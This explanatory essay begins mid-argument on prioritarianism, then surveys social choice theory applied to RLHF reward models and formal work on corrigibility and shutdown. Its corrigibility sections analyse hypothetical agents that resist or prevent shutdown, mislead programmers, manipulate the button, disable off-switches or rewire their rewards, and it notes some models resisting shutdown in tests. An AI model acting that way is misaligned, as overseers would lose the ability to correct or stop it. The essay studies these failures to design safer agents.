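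A prioritarian who measures well-being independently can accept the theorem too, as long as people's attitudes to risk in well-being match society's attitude to inequality in it. The argument begs the question against this prioritarian only if someone adds the disputed premise that utility is well-being.

People who care about fair chances would reject social independence before seeing the proof, so the argument begs the question against them if its premises must be ones a doubter would grant. It does not beg the question if the premises only need support that is independent of the conclusion, because social independence is supported by its plausibility for one person's choices, which has nothing to do with utilitarianism. But that support is weaker for a society. When Ann gambles alone, any chance she gives up is her own, whereas a government that gives Ann the kidney takes away Bob's chance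 of getting it.

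## Voting axioms applied to AI trained on human feedback

Developers of language models also have to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give answers like the ones they preferred. Several researchers have treated these people as voters and the answers as candidates, and asked which of Arrow's conditions the training satisfies.

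### How a reward model learns

An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. From many such choices, a separate reward model learns to give each answer a number r, its reward. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, under which a randomly chosen annotator prefers answer y to answer z with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. This is the same as minimizing a loss to which each comparison contributes

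log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))).

A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the winner's reward is 2 higher than the loser's, and about 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Developers then train the language model to give answers with high rewards, while penalizing it for drifting too far from how it answered before.

The formula treats annotators as noisy judges of a single underlying quality, which is reasonable if they are checking arithmetic. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if annotators disagree about what makes an answer good, fitting one reward to all their choices aggregates their preferences.

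### Why the result is a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that the learned rewards rank answers exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count does, assuming unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any number.

The proof is short. If the model predicts too few wins for an answer, slightly raising that answer's reward reduces the loss, and if it predicts too many, slightly lowering the reward does. So at the minimum loss, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one. Answers with higher rewards have higher predicted win rates, and therefore higher actual ones. The average win rate is the Borda count on a different scale, so the rewards rank answers by Borda count.

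Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. If a colour gets a point each time someone prefers it to another colour, red has 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to their choices gives:

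| | People who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red is better than blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red is better than green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue is better than green | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction about a pair is wrong, but the average win rates are right. In both columns, red's is 70%, blue's is 60% and green's is 20%.

The more strongly developers optimize for reward, the more often the language model then answers "red". If it started out equally likely to name each colour, mild optimization might produce red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. With ten times as much weight on the reward, it would answer red about 95% of the time.

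If green were not an option, blue would win by three votes to two. Blue would also win, by 8 points to 7, if the first two people moved green to last place, even though nobody would have changed how they rank red against blue. This dependence on green violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and Maura-Rivero and colleagues count the violation as a defect of RLHF. Under Maskin's argument it would not be a defect, because the two people who put green between red and blue seem to have a stronger preference than the three who put blue just above red.

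The objection about near copies is more serious here than in elections. Green could be a clumsier wording of red, and such copies are normal in RLHF because language models often generate several wordings of the same answer. As Halpern and colleagues note, the number of paraphrases depends on how developers sample and filter answers as much as on what anyone wants. They describe a condition from Procaccia and colleagues that requires the other rewards to hardly change when a near copy is added. This condition is weaker than IIA, since it keeps the argument about spoilers but still lets strength of preference count.

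Developers can also change the voting rule without changing the loss. Many collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Fitting rewards to those labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Blue beats both other colours, so it would win.

No such change recovers how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants that learns whether to mention Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose this information has a utility of −1 for the 80% of users with high incomes, who find it a nuisance, and 20 for everyone else. Mentioning the grants then has an average utility of 3.2, but most comparisons go against it, so the assistant learns to leave them out. They prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by their average utility.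 They also consider a method that did so dangerous, because it would give great power to whoever had the most extreme preferences.

### Whether Arrow's and Sen's theorems limit RLHF

Mishra drew stronger conclusions in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023). Mishra argued from Arrow's theorem that no voting rule lets annotators train a model while respecting democratic norms, that is, treating them all equally. Sen's theorem shows that the Pareto condition can conflict with each person's control of a private sphere, and Mishra concluded from it that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

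Arrow's theorem does not support the first conclusion. Under the idealized conditions above, RLHF treats all annotators alike, always produces a complete and transitive ranking, and never overrules a unanimous preference. It does violate IIA, so Mishra's conclusion follows only if IIA is itself a democratic norm.

Mishra illustrates Sen's theorem with three statements a model might make about a political party:

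1. It is fascist.
2. It is not fascist.
3. The matter is complicated.

Annotator A ranks the statements 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets B decide between 1 and 3, and also between 2 and 3. The result is B's ranking, which respects the only preference A and B share, that 3 is better than 1. A conflict does arise if B instead ranks the statements 1, 2, 3, A decides between 1 and 3, and B decides between 2 and 3. Then 3 must be above 1 and 2 above 3, so 2 must be above 1, but both annotators prefer 1 to 2.

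Even in this version, it is unclear why either choice should be private. Sen's example was the colour of a person's own walls, but what one model tells everybody is not private in that way. If users could adjust their own assistants, what each assistant said might be private, but then the conflict would arise only if people also cared what other people's assistants said. Mishra's proposal to align models with particular groups is a partial step towards that kind of adjustment.

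Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, explain why voting theorems need adjusting before they can apply to RLHF. In the standard theory, a fixed set of voters ranks a short list of candidates to choose a winner. In RLHF, each annotator sees only a few of the unlimited possible answers, the annotators may not resemble the users, and the result is a way to score answers that nobody has compared. These differences are a reason to check whether each axiom's justification in elections still holds for RLHF.

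| Condition | Reason for it in elections | In RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Nobody knows in advance how people will vote | Still holds, though nobody ever sees an annotator's full ranking |
| Transitive collective ranking | The order of the votes should not decide the winner | Weaker, since a model can vary its answers and may not need a ranking |
| Pareto condition | Nobody would choose what everyone likes less | Still holds, but should also cover unseen answers and users |
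| Equal weight for voters | Citizens have equal claims | Weaker, since it is the users who have the claims |
| IIA | Spoilers, dishonest voting, distrust of strength of preference | Stronger for near copies, probably weaker for dishonesty |
| Majority's favourite wins | There is only one office to fill | Unclear, since there is no single winner |

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators, like voters, can manipulate the Borda count by answering dishonestly, but Dai and Fleisig think this matters less when there are so many answers. They cite a result on a simpler learning problem, in which about 10% of the participants had to coordinate before they could change the outcome much. The last row is the most disputed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat the majority's favourite as the right output and propose "maximal lotteries", which choose outputs at random with probabilities that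 no other lottery can beat in a majority comparison. In the colour example, this method always gives blue. If preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, it would give each colour a third of the time.

All these conditions assume that a label expresses a preference the annotator really has, and no voting rule can correct for labels that don't. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions this assumption. It suggests that people may agree that an AI should "respect autonomy" without having any considered view, and may respond differently to "be honest" and "do not deceive".

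### When a learned reward overrules everyone

The Borda count never overrules a unanimous preference, but real reward models can. They must score answers that nobody has compared, so they cannot learn a separate number for each one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) describes each answer by a list of features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and each annotator ranks answers by such a sum with their own weights. The paper proves that if we choose the reward's weights by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, the reward can rank B above A even though every annotator prefers A. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that the published proof contains an incorrect value, but that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.

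Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found a small example that shows what goes wrong. It has one annotator, who values an answer at half its first feature plus its second. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Value to the annotator | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
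| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers C to B, but the learned reward puts B above C. Suppose the squares of the reward's two weights must add to 1. Weights of 0.45 and 0.89, which are in the same proportion as the annotator's, rank all three answers correctly and give a loss of 1.68. Weights of about 1.00 and 0.06 wrongly rank B above C but give a lower loss, 1.34. Answer A differs greatly from the others, almost entirely in the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight there makes the model much more confident about two correct predictions. B and C are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss.

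Without the limit on the weights, the model could keep the annotator's proportions and scale everything up until the loss almost vanished. But when annotators disagree, the loss itself limits the weights, because a large gap between two rewards produces a large loss if some people prefer the answer with the lower reward. The same failure can therefore occur in Ge and colleagues' setting, which has no imposed limit.

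Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail when the reward is more complex than a weighted sum. It can fail for a polynomial of any fixed degree, or for a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards and suitably bounded parameters. Three annotators and two features are enough, but the examples need more answers as the reward model grows. For polynomials of degree d they use d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For any fixed set of answers, a polynomial of high enough degree could give each answer any reward, so it could always respect unanimity. The theorem therefore means that no fixed size of reward model guarantees unanimity for every set of answers, but it doesn't show that a particular large model will violate it. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to the transformers that developers use.

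Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that the Pareto condition matters more when the voters are written principles, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a list of them. With only a few principles, one answer will often beat another on all of them. A Pareto failure then gives the higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

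This again changes the justification for the axioms. Principles do not vote dishonestly, and they have no claim to equal treatment, so a developer can give honesty more weight than politeness. The Pareto condition is compelling if the list of principles includes everything that matters. If it leaves something out, an answer could be better on every listed principle and still be worse overall. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that research on the method usually takes this list, the constitution, as given, which in practice may mean that a company board decides on it.

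Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They then tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful answer for 4% of these prompts, one trained on the helpfulness half for 52%, and one trained on both for 25%. Pooling the labels into one reward therefore produced a compromise between the two principles that nobody had chosen. This is not a Pareto failure, because the principles disagree about these answers.

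Hollender and Kraiczy also prove a positive result. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, at least two voters have different priorities, and the comparisons are spread evenly over every direction in which two answers can differ, with differences of equal size. Then minimizing the loss never overrules a unanimous preference, even about answers nobody has compared. Spreading the comparisons evenly is not enough if the sizes vary. In the small example, the differences between A and the other two answers were both larger and more numerous than the difference between B and C, and the model fit the former at the expense of the latter.

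### Majorities and cycles

Even with ideal data, such a reward can contradict majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. If 51% of the votes favour one set of weights and 49% another, a rule that always sides with the majority must adopt the first set completely, and switch to the second if two percent of the votes change. A developer might prefer a compromise between the two. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which aims to represent groups in proportion to their size, likewise obtains rules that satisfy majority consistency only in a limiting case.

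*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports a 2025 theorem by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF ranks first any answer that beats all the others by majority vote, if a single person labels each comparison. Under that condition, the "majority" for each pair is just the person who labeled it. If we asked one of the five people at random to compare red with blue, there would be a 40% chance of getting red, and a reward that agreed with that label would contradict most of the group. With many labels for every pair, the Borda result applies instead.

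If majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, no reward can agree with all of them, because a reward gives each answer a number and numerical order has no cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that with three or more annotators, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, although Dong and colleagues describe this as happening when the number of annotators grows. The theorem assumes that annotators form their rankings at random, with better answers more likely to rank near the top.

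The claim that there is at least one cycle is weak when there are many answers. Three people who rank three answers at random produce a cycle only one time in eighteen, but a thousand answers contain over 166 million sets of three. Liu and colleagues also show that an answer that beats all the others becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly as one over the square root of that number. To show this, they assume that no answer is more than some fixed factor better than another. This is doubtful for many prompts, because it means even nonsense has a minimum chance of being preferred to the best answer.

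Studies differ on how common cycles are in real data, partly because they count different things. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgments of AI-made graphics, tested 80 cases on each of nine criteria. On every criterion, the share of cases with cycles was no higher than the 21% that random rankings would produce. The designers seem to have weakly similar tastes rather than splitting into factions. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters ranking language models, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a well-known benchmark. But that count covers every combination of three measures and three models, and speed and accuracy often conflict, so it is weak evidence about human annotators.

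Whether a cycle appears also depends on which answers the reward model can distinguish. In an example from Dong and colleagues, three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next by two thirds to one third. If the model's features do not distinguish two of the answers, the cycle disappears, but the model also loses a real difference between them. They prove that a reward model's error is the sum of the error from what its features miss and the error from what no single reward can fit. On three real datasets, the total error was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail.

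### What developers can use

The Pareto theorems show that a failure is possible for some annotators and some answers, but they don't show how common it is. Developers can measure that by taking the pairs that all annotators, or all principles, rank the same way and counting how often the reward reverses the ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues propose a training method that penalizes these reversals and also penalizes rankings that contradict a majority. On real data with separate labels for each annotator, it produced 16% fewer violations than the ordinary fit. They also let each answer's reward depart slightly from the weighted sum, and prove that small departures are enough to satisfy the axioms. But those adjustments exist only for answers in the data, so they can't help with new ones.

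Ge and colleagues designed another rule that uses weighted sums and satisfies both the Pareto condition and majority consistency. It works because they assume that every annotator's ranking also comes from a weighted sum of the same features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) states a similar assumption openly, treating alignment as this kind of voting problem when people's utilities are weighted sums of shared features. The guarantee does not cover someone who objects to an answer because of something the features do not record. Most of the theorems also assume that the features stay fixed and that training finds the smallest possible loss, so a developer who retrains the whole network or stops training early cannot rely on them without further evidence.

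The advice about data relies less on theory. In the small example, the model ignored a clear preference because the two answers were so alike. Developers can correct for this by rescaling the differences or collecting more comparisons of the kind it ignored. Choosing between the Borda count and majority rule is harder because the choice depends on the prompt. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller, who thought that the Borda count often works well but that key normative decisions might call for majority rule. An explanation of long division that nearly everyone finds acceptable is probably better than one that 60% love and the rest cannot follow. On a question about abortion, though, the Borda count may favor an answer that most people rank second only because it is vague.

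## Corrigibility: from informal description to shutdown theorems

Developers may end up with the wrong reward however carefully they combine people's judgments, and they will then want to correct or switch off the system that learned it. A capable system with the wrong goal may have a reason to stop them, since it can usually achieve more of that goal if it keeps running. To rule this out, researchers first had to say what accepting correction means, and their definitions differ.

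### What the lists of conditions leave out

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, began with an informal description. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

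They then narrowed the problem to a shutdown button and looked for a utility function that would make an agent:

1. shut down if someone presses the button;
2. have no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. have no incentive to press it or get someone else to;
4. create other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise maximize U_N, the programmers' first attempt at writing down their goals.

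The formal list leaves out corrections short of shutdown, the repair of safety measures and most of the honesty requirement. Lying to stop someone pressing the button breaks the second condition, but the agent may lie about anything else. The list also adds the third condition, because an agent that wanted to be shut down might otherwise do damage until someone pressed the button, and the fifth, because a machine that did nothing would otherwise qualify.

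*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) keeps three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. Thornley acknowledges that this drops the condition on successors.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) counts the problem as solved if expected human utility is at least zero. Its three conditions are obedience (the agent and any subagents shut down when told to), vigilance (partly a demand on the human, who must order shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping) and caution (shutdown does no harm on average).

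In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the button with a request and applies the conditions only in specified circumstances, mainly when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad also lets the agent encourage its own shutdown, which would be welcome in such a case.

| | Soares, informal | Soares, formal | Thornley | Carey and Everitt | Thorstad |
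|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts other corrections | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Is honest | Yes | About the button | About the button | Enough for the human to decide | About requests |
| Repairs safety measures | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Successors obey too | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Does not cause its own shutdown | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pursues its goal well | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
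| Shutdown is harmless | No | No | No | Yes | No |

An agent could therefore satisfy Thornley's conditions after building a successor that ignores the button.

The lists also differ on whether the aim is obedience or a good result. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that neither corrigibility nor net benefit to humans guarantees the other, using a counterexample for each direction. In the first, an assistant's proposed action is worth −2 to people and shutdown is worth −1. The assistant tells the truth and waits for approval, but its overseer approves everything, so the result is −2. In the second, the action has a small positive value and shutdown is worth 0. The assistant disables its off-switch and acts at once, which benefits people but is not corrigible.

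In the first example, a vigilant overseer would have ordered a shutdown, but people would still have lost 1 because shutdown itself does harm. Carey and Everitt proved that obedience, vigilance and caution together guarantee that people are not worse off on average. The guarantee depends on the overseer and the situation as well as the machine.

### Making an agent indifferent to the button

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI then has a reason to take control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

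Suppose an agent has the utility function U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and U_S, which rewards shutting down with utility c, if someone does. The agent's best honest action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that someone will. The agent can also mislead its programmers, which lowers that chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Either action reduces its utility by 1.

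| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Act honestly | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c |
| Mislead | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c |

The agent misleads people if c is below 7.75 and provokes them if c is above 10.25. As manipulation becomes easier, the safe range shrinks towards 10. The right value of c also changes whenever the agent's prospects change, for instance if it wins a lottery.

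Utility indifference adjusts the value automatically. After an action a, the agent gets a bonus if someone presses the button:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without the shutdown, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is therefore E[U_N | not pressed, a] whether or not someone presses the button, so it has no incentive to change the probability of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, the bonus is fixed and the agent does best by shutting down.

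Soares and colleagues proved that this works as described, but found it insufficient for two reasons. One is that the agent has no incentive to make sure shutdown works. If it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, for example, it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. If the machines can't stop, the agent expects less from U_S, but the bonus rises by the same amount.

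The other problem is that the agent can raise its expected utility by "managing the news". Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so its expected utility is 10. So the agent builds the arm, which violates the third condition.

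Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix the coin problem, but considered the first problem harder. If "otherwise maximize U_N" means behaving exactly like a U_N maximizer until someone presses the button, the agent cannot use any resources to keep its successors obedient, so the fifth condition conflicts with the fourth. Requiring obedient successors no matter what resources that takes is no better, since the agent might then waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. The informal description leaves open how much the agent should devote to obedience, which a formal description has to specify.

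### Why an agent would interfere with the button

Thornley's first theorem does not assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. The agent has three options:

- Leave: someone presses the button with probability g.
- Prevent: the agent lowers the probability to f.
- Cause: the agent raises the probability to h.

Its choice affects only this probability. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately, and otherwise it carries on. Thornley makes six assumptions, some of which have simpler names here:

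- Menu-independence: how the agent ranks two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Transitivity.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts what would follow each action at the next step, and judges the action by that prediction.
- Better chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a smaller one.
- Indifference to shifts: moving probability between two prospects that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
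- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: the agent is indifferent between two trajectories, or complete sequences of states and actions, that differ only in whether it chose Leave, Prevent or Cause.

The theorem is that an agent that prefers staying on to shutting down will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers shutting down will reliably choose Cause.

To follow the proof, let f, g and h be 10%, 50% and 90%. By indifference to attempted button manipulation, the agent is indifferent between staying on after choosing Prevent and staying on after choosing Leave, all else equal. Indifference to shifts extends this from single trajectories to lotteries over them. The agent therefore faces the same two prospects, On and Off, whichever action it takes. By backward induction, it treats Prevent as a 90% chance of On, Leave as a 50% chance and Cause as a 10% chance. If it prefers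 On to Off, the better chances condition implies that it prefers Prevent to the other two. Menu-independence ensures that these comparisons still hold when all three actions are available, and transitivity links the steps.

An agent that lacks a preference between On and Off also lacks one between Prevent and Leave. If it is exactly indifferent, it might still choose Prevent at random, but any small disadvantage to Prevent would make it prefer Leave.

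The conclusion follows almost directly from the premises. If an agent wants to stay on, can make this more likely without giving anything up, and doesn't mind doing so, it will. Thornley values the theorem mainly as a checklist of assumptions, because to be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, we must be sure that it violates at least one of them.

Thornley's other two theorems are more surprising. The second implies that useful agents will usually have a preference about shutdown if their preferences are complete and transitive. Suppose such an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. For example, if it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2,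 it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to that long life.

The third theorem drops the assumption that the agent can interfere without giving anything up. Suppose the agent is patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If it places no value on being switched on for a step in which it discovers nothing, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown before the second step. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

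### Whether a request changes the result

Thorstad accepts the proof but objects that, in Thornley's setting, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. A request could change an AI's choice. Similarly, Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but drops it when told to.

First, a shutdown request is evidence that staying on may be harmful. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 6. An urgent request convinces the agent that staying on carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. Staying on is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so the agent prefers to shut down. All six assumptions still hold, but the theorem now predicts that the agent will try to cause its own shutdown.

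Second, the agent may care about the request itself. An agent that respects human wishes will not be indifferent between complying with a request to stop and defying it, even if everything afterwards is the same, so it violates indifference to attempted button manipulation.

The first point works only if the agent's goal resembles ours. An agent that wants paperclips may take our alarm as evidence that it is about to make many of them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) similarly criticizes the "off-switch game", the best-known model of an AI that treats a shutdown order as evidence, for assuming that the AI is already trying to maximize human utility. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even an AI with that goal can defer less when either it or the human has more information.

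The second point refutes the assumption for agents that care about requests, but such an agent may still interfere. If it values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 6, lowering the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10% raises its expected value by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. It will still choose Prevent if its aversion to defying people is less than 1.6.

The best reply to Thorstad builds on this. Thornley had already considered training agents to dislike manipulating the button, and argued that nobody could be confident that the dislike was general or strong enough. An agent penalized for blocking the button may learn to avoid only the penalized methods, and could still hide its behaviour, mislead or threaten people, or build a decoy button. A dislike strong enough in training may also fail when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity.

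Thorstad answers that developers need to train this specific dislike only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop. It is a much weaker claim that an AI does not always do what we want. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that sometimes disobeys but is not going to eat its owner. This seems right as a criticism of anyone who cites the theorem alone as evidence that AI will resist shutdown in a catastrophe, since they also need a premise about how little the AI will care. But Thornley was asking what would give developers assurance, and hoping that an AI will turn out to care enough does not give them that.

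Thorstad's setting also puts the request before the agent's decision, although Thorstad's second condition forbids the agent from preventing requests. If an agent hides a problem so that nobody asks it to stop, it has no request to respect. Caring about human wishes helps here only if it includes the wishes people would have if they knew more.

Researchers have seen some current models resist shutdown in artificial tests, but Thorstad considers this evidence too limited to show what would happen in a catastrophe.

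### Treating all goals as equally likely

Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), concerns which goals an AI will learn. As Thorstad presents it, they assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations the agent met in training. The agent then meets a new situation where it can shut down or move on to other states, none of which it visited in training.

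Suppose an agent can remain forever in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If it is very patient, it goes to the state with the highest reward. Training has not constrained these rewards, so each state is equally likely to have the highest, and the agent chooses shutdown one time in ten. For any reward function that favours shutdown, the proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state to which the agent can keep returning. If the agent is patient enough, shutdown is then no longer its best choice. The more such states there are, the more swaps are possible, and the less likely the agent is to choose shutdown.

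Thorstad objects that learning doesn't work like this. If you come across someone's unattended albino snake, you will probably leave it alone, even if you have never been in that situation, because you have learned about theft in general. Listing more alternatives, such as using it to scare children, hardly changes the probability. AI systems also learn general features that guide them in new cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues on similar grounds. We can infer little about what an agent will do with the values it has from what it would do under most rearrangements of those values.

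A defender could drop exact equality and argue that training rarely covers shutdown requests or catastrophes, so what a system learns elsewhere may not carry over. Thorstad agrees this is a reasonable concern. In the example with ten states, training would have to make shutdown nine times as likely as each alternative to have the highest reward for a 50% chance of shutdown having it, and 891 times as likely for a 99% chance. But training may well achieve this, as it presumably does with snakes. Whether it does depends on how AI systems generalize, and assuming equal likelihood presupposes an answer.

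### One reward or several in order of priority

Nayebi draws a broader conclusion, that no single reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a certain class of environments. This class has three special features:

- An action, OFF, shuts the agent down and gives it a reward of 0 for ever.
- Another action, REWIRE, replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
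- Some states are catastrophic for people but give the agent a positive reward.

These features largely explain the result. If genuine rewards never exceed 10, REWIRE might give a reward of 21 at every step. An agent that values each step at 90% of the one before gets a total of 21/(1 − 0.9) = 210 from REWIRE, and at most 100 without it. REWIRE gives the higher total for any choice of genuine rewards, because its constant reward is always set above them.

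But this assumes that the agent wants whatever number it will receive. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function would see no benefit in replacing that function. Soares and colleagues had this kind of agent in mind when they argued that agents resist changes to their goals. Nayebi's premise is reasonable for some ways of training AI, but it doesn't follow from having a single reward.

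The other two features are also strong assumptions. An agent that gets a reward of 0 for shutting down and a positive reward for continuing will continue, but a reward function could penalize it for continuing after an order to stop. The agent might then try to prevent the order, as Soares and colleagues found. In the third case, the proof assumes that the reward is wrong and adds a state with a very high reward that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe. The result is best understood as a warning about badly specified rewards that an agent can tamper with.

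Nayebi's way out is to give the assistant five separate utilities, in order of priority:

1. Deference: 1 for waiting for a human's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off-switch working.
3. Truthfulness.
4. Avoiding irreversible effects.
5. Usefulness at the task.

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of these, with weights chosen so that lower priorities cannot outweigh higher ones. Suppose usefulness ranges from −1 to 1 and the mildest penalty for an irreversible effect is 0.5. Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval lowers the deference term by 2 × 10 = 20. The most the assistant could gain is 2 × 6 on truthfulness, 5 on irreversible effects and 2 on usefulness, or 19, so it always waits. Nayebi shows in the same way that it tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects.

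This restores some of the honesty that the formal lists had dropped. But a weighted sum is still a single number, so using a single number was not the obstacle. Nayebi proves this in a one-step setting where the assistant can only act, wait or switch itself off, so it cannot choose REWIRE. An assistant will unsurprisingly wait if waiting earns it the largest reward, so the theorem is more informative about how large the weights have to be. Nayebi also bounds how often the assistant will misbehave if it has learned the utilities imperfectly.

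The extension to many steps is weaker. Nayebi assumes the condition on successors by stipulating that any agent the assistant creates inherits the same five utilities. The proof also needs the safety margins to exceed anything the agent could gain later. Nayebi notes that raising the top weight cannot achieve this if the agent values each step at half or more of the step before. The margin for irreversible effects has to meet the same requirement, which lowers the limit from a half to below a ninth. Thornley's third theorem shows that impatience makes an agent less willing to make sacrifices to survive, but an agent this impatient would be of little use. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards to tighten the bound.

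Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, since such a program could be used to solve the halting problem. Checking for violations within a fixed number of steps is feasible.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley would rather give up completeness, an axiom that critics say agents can violate without being open to exploitation. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths, however much better one is. It might prefer ten paperclips to nine in a short life, but have no preference between nine in a short life and a billion in a long one.

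"No preference" here means the agent chooses at random between the two. Thornley thinks developers can train this more easily than an aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, an assistant that manipulates its user to avoid shutdown is resisting, but not if it avoids shutdown by satisfying the user.

Together with some other conditions, POST implies that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the length of its life. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of a long life if it leaves the button alone, and that preventing a shutdown raises this chance to 90% but lowers its utility by 1.

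| | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 4 | 10 |
| Prevent | 3 | 9 |

An ordinary maximizer chooses Prevent, which has an expected utility of 8.4, over Leave, which has 7. Thornley's agent compares the options within each column and chooses Leave, which is better in both.

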